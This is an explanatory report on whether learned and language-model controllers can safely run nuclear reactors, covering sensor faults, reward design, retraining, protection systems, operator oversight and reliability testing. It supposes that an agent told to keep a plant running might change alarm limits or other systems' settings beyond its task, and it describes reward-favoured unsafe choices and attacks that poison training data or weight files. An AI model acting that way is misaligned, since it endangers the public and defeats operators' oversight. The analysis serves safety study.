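Frozen data are an ordinary problem. NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) describes how an operator at Turkey Point 4 in Florida noticed that a set of computer displays had stopped updating, and restarting them did not fix the problem. A policy that receives only the latest value can't detect this kind of fault, because a frozen reading looks the same as a steady one.

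Suppose the power reading in the Holos-Quad sticks two points below the requested power. The present and previous readings would then be equal, so the policy would respond as if the power were steady and slightly too low. It could keep turning the drums outward, by up to 30 degrees a minute, while the true power rose. It receives no temperature reading that could reveal the error.

A PID controller with the same stuck sensor would make the same kind of mistake, and its integral term would make the response stronger over time. But an engineer could calculate that response from the gains. For the learned policy, the engineer would have to simulate the fault and repeat the simulation for other stuck values, because the response to one value doesn't determine the response to another.

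Replacing a missing reading with zero at full power creates an apparent error of 100 points, which is 20 times the largest error that the Holos-Quad policy could encounter without ending its episode. Holding the last good value avoids the jump but turns a missing reading into a frozen one.

The noise tests by Tunkle and colleagues provide little evidence about faults like these. Averaging 100 readings reduces independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points to about 0.5 points, but it does not correct a sensor that always reads 5 points too low. With such a sensor, the controller would hold the power at 105% when grid demand was 100%, and its measured error would be zero.

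Extra sensors allow cross-checks, but a policy learns to make them only if its training includes cases in which the sensors disagree. If two signals always agree in the simulator, the policy does not learn which one to rely on when they conflict. The crew at Three Mile Island faced such a conflict between the pressurizer level and pressure readings.

### A reward that favours the wrong action

A policy can collect a high reward while doing something its designers never wanted. As an illustration, suppose a designer subtracts 500 points for a trip, because a trip interrupts production, and 10,000 points for fuel damage. The plant then reaches a state in which continuing to run carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage:

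cost of a trip = 500

average cost of continuing = 0.001 × 10,000 = 10

The average penalty for continuing is one-fiftieth of the penalty for a trip, so the policy avoids the trip. It would choose the trip only if the damage penalty exceeded 500,000. With fuel damage penalized 20 times as heavily as a trip, the policy would keep running until the chance of damage passed 5%, even though that ratio may look cautious.

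Even a larger penalty may not be enough, because training gives later rewards less weight. With one decision a second and γ = 0.99, the default in the software library that Tunkle and colleagues used, a penalty ten minutes away is multiplied by 0.99^600, or about 0.0024. The 500,000-point penalty then counts as about 1,200, and the average penalty for continuing falls to 1.2. The damage penalty would have to exceed 200 million points for the policy to trip the reactor. Losing the cooling water can take longer than ten minutes, which would reduce the penalty's weight further.

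Rare damage also gives the policy few examples to learn from. If each training episode carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage, there is a 25% chance of no damage in 1,400 episodes, the number in Lee and Kim's start-up study. The penalty for damage would then have no effect, however large it was. If the simulator did not model fuel damage, the penalty would have no effect however many episodes were run.

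The Holos-Quad reward has no separate term for damage, and the policy can't order a trip. If designers added a trip command that ended the episode, the policy would lose up to 200 points by using it with 100 seconds left, so training would discourage it from tripping the reactor.

Setting safety penalties very high can cause problems too, because the controller may trip the plant at the slightest disturbance or avoid acting. Tunkle and colleagues saw the second problem on a small scale when they increased the penalty for uneven drum commands and the policy hardly moved the drums.

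Seoung and Lee say that the balance between accuracy and safety penalties is difficult to set in advance. Their own reward shows why. For a water level L and a target of 50%, it is

r = 10 (if L is within 1 point of 50) − w₁(L − 50)² − w₂ max(0, 50 − L)²

The last term penalises a level below the target. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 10, the penalty is 275 when the level is 5 points too low and 25 when it is 5 points too high. When the level is falling from 70%, this discourages the policy from letting it drop past the target. When the level is rising from 30%, it starts below the target, so the last term applies immediately and favours a policy that gets above 50% quickly, even if it overshoots.

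Tracking error increased with the penalty weight in the rising-level experiments, which is consistent with overshoot but doesn't prove it. But the reported undershoot scores are much smaller than the squared errors, so the program may have counted undershoot only after the level first reached 50%, which would remove the incentive to overshoot. The printed formula isn't enough to determine which behaviour the reward encouraged, even though the task had only one target and two valves.

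### Changes after approval

Retraining a learned controller replaces the fitted numbers that engineers approved, and the new policy may behave differently even if the reward and the simulator stay the same. In the VSLLIM experiments, only six of 25 training runs produced a policy that completed the start-up. The Holos-Quad policy got worse when training continued past the point where it performed best.

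An average score can hide such a change. Suppose a dangerous condition occupies one in every 10,000 seconds of a test, and retraining makes the controller's error ten times larger in that condition but leaves it unchanged elsewhere. If the error was originally the same in all conditions, the average error rises by only 0.09%. A 1% improvement in ordinary operation would more than cancel this rise, so the retrained controller would appear better.

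A controller that kept learning on the plant would be especially prone to this, because a well-run reactor spends nearly all its time in normal conditions. Fitting a network to new data can overwrite what it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Months of steady running could therefore weaken a response the policy had learned for a rare emergency. The new data would also depend on the controller's own choices. If it never let power fall below 80%, the data would include no examples from lower power.

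Updating the digital twin can introduce errors. If a temperature sensor slowly drifts, software that fits the twin to plant measurements may adjust the twin as if the reactor itself had changed. A policy retrained on that twin would then learn to control a reactor that behaves differently from the real one.

Behaviour can also drift when nobody changes the policy. A worn pump may deliver less water for the same command, and a replacement valve may move faster than the original. In a conventional loop, engineers retune the gains when such changes reduce performance. Correcting a learned policy means retraining it, which can also alter its response to conditions unrelated to the pump or valve.

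### Two failures of ordinary plant software

On August 19, 2006, both recirculation pumps at Browns Ferry 3, a boiling-water reactor in Alabama, stopped because the controllers for their variable-speed drives had become unresponsive. According to the NRC's *Information Notice 2007-15* (2007), the plant's operating company traced the failure to excessive traffic on an internal computer network. Such a network can send a message to every device, and each device spends time reading it even if it is meant for another. Too many messages can delay a device or lock it up.

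Tests at the site showed that the existing network could carry enough traffic to disable the pump controllers. A controller for equipment that cleans the feedwater had failed at the same time. Information from its manufacturer suggested that the traffic had caused this failure, but the company could not determine where the traffic came from.

The loss of flow left the reactor in a high-power, low-flow condition in which a boiling-water reactor can become unstable. The operators tripped the reactor manually, as plant procedures required. In a letter to Congress, NRC (2007) put the reactor's power at shutdown at 40%. The NRC notice does not support the claim in Washington Examiner's *Nuclear facilities vulnerable to hacks, report finds* that the event "nearly caused a meltdown". Only devices outside the safety systems stopped responding, although the NRC said that the event challenged the safety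 systems unnecessarily.

The second failure occurred at Hatch 2, a boiling-water reactor in Georgia, on March 7, 2008. *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008) reported that an engineer had updated software on a computer in the plant's business network. The update synchronised data between that computer and a control system, so restarting the computer also reset data on the control system. According to Krebs, the safety systems registered the missing data as a drop in cooling water and shut the reactor down. The shutdown lasted 48 hours.

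The plant's notification to the NRC on the day of the event describes the water level differently. The reactor lost its feedwater supply and tripped when the level fell to 3 inches above the instrument's zero mark. Emergency pumps started at 35 inches below zero, and the level dropped to about 60 inches below zero before they restored it. The top of the fuel was about 150 inches below zero, so about 90 inches of water still covered it at the lowest level.

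The safety systems therefore responded to a real loss of water, so the common account that they responded to a false low-water reading is incomplete or wrong. The reset may have disrupted equipment that supplied the feedwater, which would fit both sources, but the notification listed the cause as still under investigation. It also records that flow from one of the emergency systems oscillated until the operators took manual control, so conventional automation can also perform poorly in an emergency.

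Neither failure required a learned controller. Network congestion, unexpected links between computers, badly planned updates and false sensor readings can affect any digital control system. Model predictive control can also produce bad actions if its objectives are poorly chosen, though its designers can write limits on temperature or power directly into the calculation.

Learning itself makes a controller dependent on its training simulator, and it can cause unpredictable responses to unfamiliar inputs and unintended changes during retraining. It also makes faults harder to find. At Browns Ferry, engineers could increase the data traffic until the pump controllers failed, which showed them the cause and how much traffic triggered it. A wrong action by a neural network may result from thousands of fitted numbers acting together, with no single faulty instruction to correct.

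### Falsified signals and lost links

An attacker might be able to deliberately cause effects similar to those at Browns Ferry, although Nuclear Engineering International notes that Browns Ferry was not a cyber attack. Chatham House's *Cyber Security at Civil Nuclear Facilities* (2015) warned that the risk was growing as plants came to rely more on digital systems and commercial off-the-shelf software. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Playing catch up on cyber safety*, the industry's strong physical security and unusual control software had made security seem already covered.

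Known weaknesses can go uncorrected for some time. Before the shutdown at Hatch, technicians knew that business and control computers could communicate in both directions, but they had not yet fixed the problem. Krebs also describes a US Government Accountability Office report on the Tennessee Valley Authority, which ran Browns Ferry. The office found that the company's internet-connected corporate network was linked to systems that controlled power production.

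An attacker could make a learned controller act on a false value by falsifying a sensor signal, without changing the controller itself. Conventional controllers share this weakness. With a learned controller, an attacker could also alter the training data or the file that stores the controller's fitted numbers. An engineer can compare a suspect file with an approved copy, but can't find a harmful change by reading the numbers.

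Remote control also depends on communication links, which in the PUR-1 test carried signals between three states. Such links fail for ordinary reasons. On the same day as the Hatch shutdown, a telephone outage cut Vermont Yankee's dedicated line to the NRC, and the frozen computer system at Turkey Point stopped that plant from sending emergency data to the agency. Neither of these links controlled a reactor.

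The effect of a lost control link depends partly on whether the last command set a drum speed or a drum angle. The Holos-Quad policy commands a speed. If the local equipment kept following the last speed it received, a 30-second outage could turn the drums by up to 15 degrees. If the policy commanded an angle instead, the drums would stop at that angle. That is safer at first, but xenon would keep changing the reactivity for hours. A slow link makes the controller act on old readings, which can cause oscillation like that in the delayed-motor example.

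### Controllers built on language models

A language model can state something false fluently and confidently. If it advised operators, it might report that a valve was closed when the plant data showed it open. If it issued commands, the same kind of error could cause a rod movement that was wrong for the state of the reactor. According to the Southwest Research Institute study, anomalous outputs, sometimes called hallucinations, are always possible in AI systems.

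Lee and colleagues cite tests in which models that process both images and text had to estimate quantities such as an object's speed from video. The models were only 50 to 53% accurate. Removing the video barely reduced their performance, which suggests that they relied mainly on typical values from their training. When the researchers changed the scale of the numbers supplied, the models often reverted to those typical values. A reactor controller that failed in the same way would ignore an unusual reading and issue the command that normally works. The paper dates from 2025, so newer models may do better. Its small rod-command model also does not use video.

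A language model can also give different commands for the same plant readings, because it often chooses each piece of text at random from a probability distribution. Developers can turn off this random choice, but small changes in the wording or format of the input may still change the command. Small errors are particularly serious in numbers written as text, because moving a decimal point one place changes the value tenfold.

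Small error rates add up when a controller acts often. Each command from Lee and colleagues' model contains six numbers. If, for example, each number were acceptable 99.9% of the time and errors were independent, about 0.6% of commands would contain at least one bad number. At one command a minute, there would be between eight and nine bad commands a day.

A language model poses a further risk when it works as an agent, which can use software tools and take a series of steps towards a goal. If an agent with broad access were told to keep a plant running, it might change an alarm limit or another system's settings instead of correcting the underlying problem. The more of the plant's systems it could reach, the more ways it would have to act outside its assigned task. Lee and colleagues' model can only complete a line of numbers, so it could not take such steps unless engineers connected it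 to other software.

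## Would the safety systems or the operators stop a wrong action?

In most cases, the safety systems or the operators would stop a wrong action. Safety analysts assume that a reactor's control system can malfunction, and the protection system can trip the reactor regardless of what the controller commands. Idaho National Laboratory (INL) relied on this arrangement in the PUR-1 test. The protection is strongest against a power rise in a running reactor. It is weaker in a shut-down reactor, in the period after a trip, and against a controller that often makes mistakes.

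### Control faults that designers already analyse

The *AP1000 Design Control Document*, which describes Westinghouse's reactor and its safety analysis, treats an uncontrolled withdrawal of control rods as a fault of moderate frequency. It lists a control system malfunction as one possible cause, and the calculation doesn't depend on why the system malfunctioned. A learned policy that commanded the same withdrawal would therefore cause an accident that engineers have already studied.

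The start-up calculation assumes that reactivity rises faster than it would if the two strongest consecutive groups of rods came out together at their top speed of 45 inches a minute. It also assumes that the trip that should act at 25% of full power acts at 35%, and that the most effective rod fails to fall. Even under these unfavourable assumptions, the fuel's negative feedback limits the power burst, the other rods end it, and the analysis predicts no damage to the fuel or its cladding.

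For a reactor already producing power, the document considers reactivity rates of up to 0.0011 a second. Without feedback, the highest rate would make the light-water reactor in the earlier example prompt critical in about six seconds. During fast withdrawals, neutron detectors trip the reactor before much of the extra heat reaches the water. During slow withdrawals, a second trip based on coolant temperature and pressure shuts the reactor down.

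At full power, slow rod withdrawals come closer to the cooling limit than fast ones, because the heat reaching the water keeps pace with the rising neutron count. A learned controller that withdrew the rods slowly could therefore use up more of the safety margin than one that pulled them out at full speed. In the analysis, the reactor trips in time in both cases.

The outcome is worse when a single rod comes out alone, because power concentrates around that rod and the trip may come too late to keep all the nearby fuel within its cooling limit. An insulating film of steam could cover up to 5% of the fuel rods. Westinghouse accepts this outcome in its analysis because control rods move in groups, so no single fault in the control equipment can withdraw one rod at full power. That would take several wiring faults or repeated operator errors.

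That argument depends on the rods being wired to move in groups. If a learned controller commanded each rod separately, as one of the Holos-Quad policies commanded its drums, a single bad output could withdraw one rod. Engineers would have to redo the analysis or keep the rods wired in groups. Guidance that the NRC revised in 2016 already calls for analysis of control failures that move one or several rods, move them out of sequence, or change reactivity through the boron system. The NRC's *Uncontrolled Control Rod Assembly Withdrawal at Power*, a draft review standard for the NuScale small reactor, also lists a malfunctioning control system as a cause of such withdrawals.

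### From sensor to falling rods

The controller takes no part in the trip process described in the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*. Each sensor feeds a bistable, an electronic switch that turns off when the reading passes a fixed limit, such as 2,385 pounds per square inch for high pressurizer pressure. When a bistable turns off, it releases a relay in each of two separate sets of logic circuits, called trains. Once the bistables in two of the four channels have turned off, each train cuts the current that holds its own circuit breaker closed. The two breakers are in series, so opening either one cuts power to the rod drives and lets the rods fall.

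Voting prevents one false high reading from shutting down the plant. It also ensures that if any two of the four channels are dead, the other two will still trip the reactor.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes another common arrangement, "one out of two taken twice", in which four water-level switches form two pairs. The reactor trips when at least one switch in each pair responds. Two dead switches would block this trip only if they were in the same pair.

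### How often the controller makes a demand

A protection system is very reliable but not perfect. The rate of unprotected events, in which the plant needs a trip and doesn't get one, is

unprotected events per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

If a controller causes one demand a year and the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands, an unprotected event occurs on average once in 10,000 years.

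Estimates based on operating records are better than that. INL (1998) examined protection systems in reactors built by Combustion Engineering, another US manufacturer. Their average probability of failure, not counting manual trips, was between 6.5 and 7.5 in a million, depending on the design group. The table shows the average time between unprotected events at the two failure rates.

| Demands caused by the controller | Protection fails once in 10,000 demands | Protection fails 7.5 times in a million |
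|---|---|---|
| One every ten years | 100,000 years | 1.3 million years |
| One a year | 10,000 years | 133,000 years |
| One a month | 830 years | 11,000 years |
| One a week | 190 years | 2,600 years |

Operators would probably disconnect a controller that tripped the plant every week. But even infrequent demands on the protection system add up across many reactors. If 400 reactors each had one demand a year and the protection failed once in 10,000 demands, one of them would have an unprotected event about every 25 years.

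The NRC uses one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years as a benchmark for a whole plant. This is the same number as in the first example, but it measures core damage, which an unprotected event need not cause. In one AP1000 case that starts from 10% power with strong negative feedback, the rods come out completely, no protection acts, and the power settles at about 35%. Core damage can also follow an event in which the trip works but the cooling fails. The benchmark covers every cause of core damage, so a single controller that reached it would leave no allowance for pipe breaks, fires or power failures.

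In NRC figures for two Westinghouse plants, protection-system failure contributed 6.3% of the calculated core-damage risk at Surry and 1.3% at Sequoyah. If a learned controller made demands on the protection system ten times as frequent, and these contributions grew in proportion, total core-damage risk would rise by about 57% at Surry and 12% at Sequoyah, before counting any extra demands on the cooling systems. The contributions are small only because the protection nearly always works. If it never worked, the calculated risk would be 1,300 times higher at Surry and 450 times higher at Sequoyah.

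### When several channels fail together

The multiplication above is valid only if the fault causing the demand does not also weaken the protection. Redundant channels likewise help only to the extent that they fail independently.

As an illustration, suppose each of four channels is dead, without anyone noticing, one time in 400. Three channels must be dead to block a trip that needs two votes. If they fail independently, the probability is

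4 × (1/400)³ ≈ 0.00000006

Now suppose that 1% of channel failures have a cause that disables all four at once, such as the same calibration mistake. The probability of that is

0.01 × (1/400) = 0.000025

The shared cause is 400 times more likely to block the trip than separate failures are. Adding a fifth channel of the same kind would hardly help. INL similarly found that common-cause failures make up about 99% of the estimated unavailability of the Combustion Engineering systems.

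On February 25, 1983, the protection system at Salem 1, a power reactor in New Jersey, correctly detected low water in a steam generator and sent a trip signal, but neither trip breaker opened. The operators tripped the reactor by hand within about half a minute. Both breakers had the same kind of undervoltage mechanism, and both mechanisms had stuck after poor maintenance. No one had recognised an identical failure three days earlier, because an operator had pressed the manual trip at almost the same moment as the automatic signal.

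Westinghouse plants now have a second way to open each breaker automatically. According to INL's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)*, a trip signal cuts power to the undervoltage coil and energizes a shunt trip coil, and either action opens the breaker. One fault is less likely to disable both coils because one acts when it loses power and the other when it receives power.

Control and protection share sensors in Westinghouse plants, which is another possible common cause of failure. Suppose one of four pressure channels reads falsely low and a learned controller responds by raising the pressure. The faulty channel won't vote for a trip, so the two votes required must come from the other three. If one of those is also dead, the last two can still trip the reactor. With only three channels, the same two faults would leave one working channel, which is too few for a trip.

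Four channels therefore protect against one bad shared sensor, but not against an error that affects every sensor in the same way. The hot reference column described earlier can affect every steam-generator level instrument at once. The controller would then supply too little water, and the low-level trip would come late. A trip based on a different quantity, such as coolant pressure or temperature, might still stop the event. Westinghouse plants monitor many quantities partly for this reason.

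### Protection during tests

Failures in a protection system can stay hidden until someone tests it, but testing temporarily removes part of the protection. When technicians test the logic of one train in a Westinghouse plant, that train can't trip the reactor or start emergency equipment, though the other train still can. Interlocks prevent anyone from bypassing both breakers at once.

Testing each train of the solid-state version takes about an hour, so even monthly tests would put each train out of action for only about 12 hours a year, or 0.14% of the time. Testing a sensor channel often makes a trip more likely, because technicians set that channel to the tripped state and only one more vote is needed.

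Start-up is an exception because the detectors that measure very low and intermediate power have only two channels each, and either one can trip the reactor. Technicians have to bypass a channel to test it, which leaves the trip dependent on the other. They could switch a learned controller to manual before the test so that it isn't running the reactor while the trip depends on a single channel.

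### Diluting boron in a shut-down reactor

A trip can't help much if the control rods are already in the core. In a shut-down pressurized-water reactor, dissolved boron provides part of the margin that keeps the chain reaction from restarting. Adding unborated water gradually removes that margin. Lee and Kim let their learned policy control boron dilution during start-up, so a learned controller could plausibly be given this task.

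If the water mixes evenly, the boron concentration falls as

C(t) = C₀ e^(−Qt/V)

where C₀ is the initial concentration, Q the flow of unborated water and V the volume of water being mixed. The time until the reactor becomes critical is therefore

t = (V / Q) ln(C₀ / C_crit)

For an AP1000 in cold shutdown, the safety analysis assumes that unborated water flows at 175 gallons a minute into about 19,400 gallons of coolant. The boron concentration starts at 1,675 parts per million, and the reactor becomes critical when it falls to 1,483, which would take about 13 minutes at that flow.

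The automatic protection begins to act after about 11 minutes. It compares the neutron count with the count about 50 minutes earlier, and closes valves to stop the dilution if the count has risen enough. The two-minute margin is narrow, but the assumptions are deliberately unfavourable, including a low water level and one rod stuck out of the core. With more water in the circuit, the protection acts after about half an hour and the margin is wider.

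At full power, the AP1000 is much better protected. Dilution adds reactivity at no more than 0.000008 per second, over a hundred times slower than the fastest rod withdrawal in the analysis. A trip inserts the rods and automatically shuts off the unborated water. Dilution would have to continue for more than five hours after the trip to overcome the rods. During refuelling, operators lock the dilution valves shut, which would block commands from software as well as from people.

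Older plants had trouble detecting dilution. NRC's *Information Notice No. 93-32* (1993) describes an automatic system in several Westinghouse plants that acted when the neutron count doubled. The owner of Comanche Peak in Texas found that the supporting analysis left out instrument errors and used a general curve that did not fit its reactor. Much of the dilution could have occurred before the system responded. After meeting plant owners and Westinghouse, the NRC reported that the system was unreliable.

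*Summary of Boron Dilution Issues and Regulatory Actions* (Cronenberg, 2000) counts about 25 accidental dilutions reported in the late 1960s and 1970s. None made a reactor critical. Most involved human errors, such as choosing the wrong controls or miscalculating, while the plants' safety analyses had concentrated on equipment faults. If analysts study only the errors that people have made before, they may miss different errors that a learned controller could make.

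A slow dilution would probably not cause a catastrophe. A 1984 NRC evaluation attached to Cronenberg's memo estimated that boiling would hold the reactor at about 3% of full power, which is unlikely to damage fuel. NRC's *Inadvertent Boron Dilution Events (Generic Letter No. 85-05)* (1985) likewise concluded that the power rise should limit itself, but called an uncorrected dilution a "serious breakdown" in a company's control of its plant. In *Issue 104 Reduction Boron Dilution Requirements*, the NRC declined to consider looser rules because it regarded accidental criticality as unacceptable even when the risk to the public is minimal.

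Unborated water is more dangerous if it reaches the core all at once. NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-54* (1991) describes a loss of power that stops the main coolant pumps during dilution while the smaller pumps supplying unborated water keep running. The unborated water collects in one part of the circuit, and starting a main pump then pushes it into the core. One analysis of a similar sequence at a US plant found that some core damage was possible, though a break in the reactor circuit was unlikely.

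A similar pocket can form after a small leak, when steam from the core condenses elsewhere and leaves its boron behind. According to Cronenberg, an owners' group calculated under pessimistic assumptions that moving this water into the core could add reactivity of several times β and make the reactor prompt critical. The group considered this a problem of operating practice, and its remedy was to restrict pump restarts until the water had mixed.

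Starting a coolant pump is normally safe and improves cooling. But when pockets of unborated water have formed, the effect depends on where they are, which the current pressure and temperature may not show. A learned controller could easily get this wrong unless its simulator included such pockets. An interlock that blocked the pump start until the water had mixed would work with any controller.

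### Cooling after a successful trip

A trip stops the chain reaction but leaves decay heat, so the protection system also starts emergency pumps and opens their valves. These are harder to make fail-safe than the control rods, which fall when they lose power. In the Westinghouse system, emergency equipment starts only when relays gain power, and most of it needs electricity to keep running. Full tests of this equipment require a shutdown and generally alternate between the two trains every 18 months.

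A learned controller with authority over the emergency pumps could then undo the automatic action, as the operators did at Three Mile Island.

The separation also has to cover supporting equipment. A controller that could not command an emergency pump might still close a valve in the system that cools the pump's motor, or lower the water level in the tank that supplies the pump. Engineers would need to check whether emergency cooling depends on any device the controller can operate. Letting the controller operate fewer devices makes that check much easier.

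### How much time the operators have

Operators are too slow to stop a rapid power rise, but they may have time to correct dilution, a gradual loss of water or a growing xenon imbalance. For an accidental dilution during shutdown, the NRC's review criteria require at least 15 minutes between the alarm and criticality if the plant relies on its operators to stop it. In the AP1000 case above, the whole sequence takes about 13 minutes, so the plant has to rely on automatic action. British regulators generally expect automatic systems to handle the first 30 minutes of a fault.

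Within these times, operators have to notice the alarm, work out the cause and act. In its 1985 letter, the NRC did not consider it prudent to assume that operators would recognise a dilution in time without a clear alarm. At the time, many plants relied on devices such as an audible neutron counter.

Estimates of operator reliability can rest on little evidence. The 1984 evaluation first estimated that accidental criticality would occur twice per 1,000 reactor-years. It then assumed that operators warned by a neutron alarm would prevent 90% of these events, a figure it described as "based purely on judgment". That assumption cut the estimate to two per 10,000 reactor-years.

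A manual trip deserves more confidence than most other operator actions because it takes one simple movement and no diagnosis. INL's estimate for two groups of Combustion Engineering plants falls from 7.5 to 1.9 failures in a million when it includes manual trips. The improvement is only about fourfold because operators can't free a jammed rod by pressing the trip button, and they may not respond in time.

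### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why an operator who supervises an automatic system may be poorly placed to rescue it. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, including the rare, unfamiliar situations that the designers could not anticipate, which are often the hardest.

Operators also lose manual skill when they don't use it. An operator who hasn't been controlling the plant has a weaker sense of its recent behaviour, and must first work out what is happening when taking over in an emergency. Bainbridge cited research showing that people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that highly reliable automation may need more operator training, because operators get few chances to intervene.

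She also observed that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, if boron is accidentally diluted at power, reactivity rises, and a controller can keep the power steady by pushing the rods further in. The power reading looks normal, and the first clear warning may be an alarm that the rods are too far in. A learned controller that coordinated several devices could spread the correction among them and delay that alarm.

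A learned policy may make an unusual movement because it is responding to a predicted disturbance or because it has failed, and the operator may be unable to tell which. If operators override every surprising action, the plant loses much of the benefit of the learned policy, but operators who get used to accepting such actions may also accept dangerous ones.

### Automation bias and simulator studies

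Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid without checking other evidence. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested for it with students in a simplified flight simulation. All the students had accurate instruments, and some also had an aid that usually gave correct prompts. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students using it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

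Licensed reactor operators train for years and work in crews, unlike students in a short experiment. An analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments from several fields. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but made people perform worse when the automation failed. This drop in performance was greatest when automation moved from presenting information to choosing actions, as a learned controller does.

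Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear control-room simulator with different degrees of automation. They did not find the predicted trade-off, in which more automation improves routine work but worsens performance when the automation fails. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested performance during such failures.

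The nuclear study is closer to plant conditions, but it used conventional automation, whose behaviour operators can learn from written rules. It therefore provides little reassurance about supervising a neural network. A useful test would have licensed crews supervise a learned controller for many uneventful hours, introduce a rare wrong action without warning, and measure how long they took to notice it and trip the reactor.

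### One operator and several reactors

Taking over from a controller is harder for an operator who is responsible for several small reactors. Lee and Kim acknowledge that running several reactor modules from one control room gives fewer people more responsibility, and they propose automation to reduce the workload. They did not measure workload, but they describe their controller as a basis for future studies of it.

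Suppose one operator watches ten reactors, each of which needs a manual takeover once every 1,000 hours. That makes about 88 takeovers a year. If each lasts an hour, the chance that one of the other nine reactors also needs a takeover during that hour is about 0.9%, so the operator would face two problems at once roughly 0.8 times a year.

This estimate assumes that the reactors fail independently. Ten reactors running the same policy could all respond badly to the same grid disturbance or faulty software update. The operator might then have to take over all ten at once, and a second operator would not help much. A broken communication link could even prevent the operator from tripping a reactor manually, so each reactor would need local protection that works without the remote centre. Installing updates on one reactor at a time would give the operator a chance to find a fault before it reached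 the other nine.

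## Can a learned controller be shown to be reliable enough?

The risk from a learned controller depends on how often it makes a dangerous mistake. Engineers can estimate that rate by testing, prove bounds on the controller's commands, or add a simpler device that takes over when the plant nears a limit. Testing alone can't realistically establish the very low rates that safety analyses use, and a proof about a neural network doesn't cover the plant around it. A simpler device makes the problem more manageable, but safety then depends on that device and its sensors.

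### How many tests without a failure

Suppose each trial puts the controller in a new, independent situation and it fails with probability p. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

A tester who wants to claim that the failure probability is below p has to make a lucky run unlikely. If a is the largest acceptable chance that a controller with failure probability p passes every trial, then e^(−pn) = a, and

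n = ln(1/a) / p

The confidence in the claim is 1 − a. At 99% confidence, a is 0.01 and ln(1/a) is 4.6, which gives these results:

| Claimed upper limit on failures | Testing without a failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 demands | 4,600 trials |
| 1 in 10,000 demands | 46,000 trials |
| 1 in 100,000 demands | 460,000 trials |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 46 million hours, or about 5,250 years |

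The third row matches an older Finnish requirement for reactor shutdown, which STUK, Finland's nuclear safety authority, quotes in a report on software reliability. The last row is the most relevant to a controller, because a controller acts continuously and can fail at any time. At one failure in ten million hours, 400 reactors would together have a failure about every three years.

A single failure during the test raises the first figure from 4,600 trials to about 6,600. A good controller can also fail the test by bad luck. If its true failure probability is one-tenth of the claimed limit, it still has a 37% chance of failing at least once during the required trials.

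### Why long testing gives limited confidence

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask how long a program is likely to keep working after a failure-free test. They assume a constant but unknown failure rate and an observer who knows nothing about it beforehand. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

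t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of running for another million.

An observer may have other reasons for confidence, such as the developer's record. But Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after 1,000 hours of testing, an observer can conclude that the program will probably run for a million hours without failing only if they already believed almost that much before the test. A good record doesn't justify such a strong belief. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 92%.

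Finding and fixing faults also improves reliability less over time, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large programs where about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli of NASA make a similar argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), for a system allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy of the system running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

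They also examined whether engineers could predict high reliability from the improvement seen during debugging. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six versions. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

Butler and Finelli's target suits flight controls, which an aircraft can't do without. A reactor controller with a separate protection system behind it could have a much less demanding target. Even so, testing to the ten-million-hour limit in the table is impossible on a real plant.

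### What simulated trials can count for

Butler and Finelli describe an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. Reactor load following may qualify. If a simulator runs 1,000 times faster than the plant, the 5,250 years of testing shrink to 5.25 years on one processor, or 19 days on 100 processors. This is feasible, but the result applies to the plant only if the simulated trials represent how the plant operates.

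Reliability tests have to use the right mix of situations. Software reliability depends on the conditions that trigger defects as well as on the defects themselves, according to *A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Software Reliability*, which describes tests on the control system of an experimental loop at INL's Advanced Test Reactor.

For example, suppose a controller fails in one of every ten cases with a stuck sensor, and never otherwise. If 1 in 100 real demands involves a stuck sensor, its true failure probability is 1 in 1,000. But if the simulated tests include a stuck sensor only once in 10,000 trials, the controller has about a 95% chance of passing all 4,600 trials. If stuck sensors were as common in the tests as in real demands, that chance would be 1%.

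The simulator also has to include every effect that matters. Littlewood and Strigini recommend estimating separately the chance that a modelling assumption is wrong. Suppose engineers think there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits something that would make the controller fail on 1 in 100 demands. That doubt adds 1 in 10,000 to the estimated failure probability, and running more trials on the same simulator can't reduce it.

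Trials also have to be independent. An hour of steady running contains 3,600 one-second decisions, but they are nearly identical and provide much less evidence than 3,600 separate disturbances. Each trial also needs an automatic check of whether the controller passed, which is difficult if the danger is an uneven power distribution that the simulator doesn't calculate.

Reliability trials have to start again after a controller is retrained, because trials of the old version provide little evidence about the new one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a small repair to a program can introduce a new fault of any severity, and they see no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the program for a long time. The same applies to a retrained policy. Repeating 46,000 ten-minute trials in a real-time simulation would take 320 days on one processor, or about three days on 100. Replacing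 the lost operating experience on a real reactor would take years.

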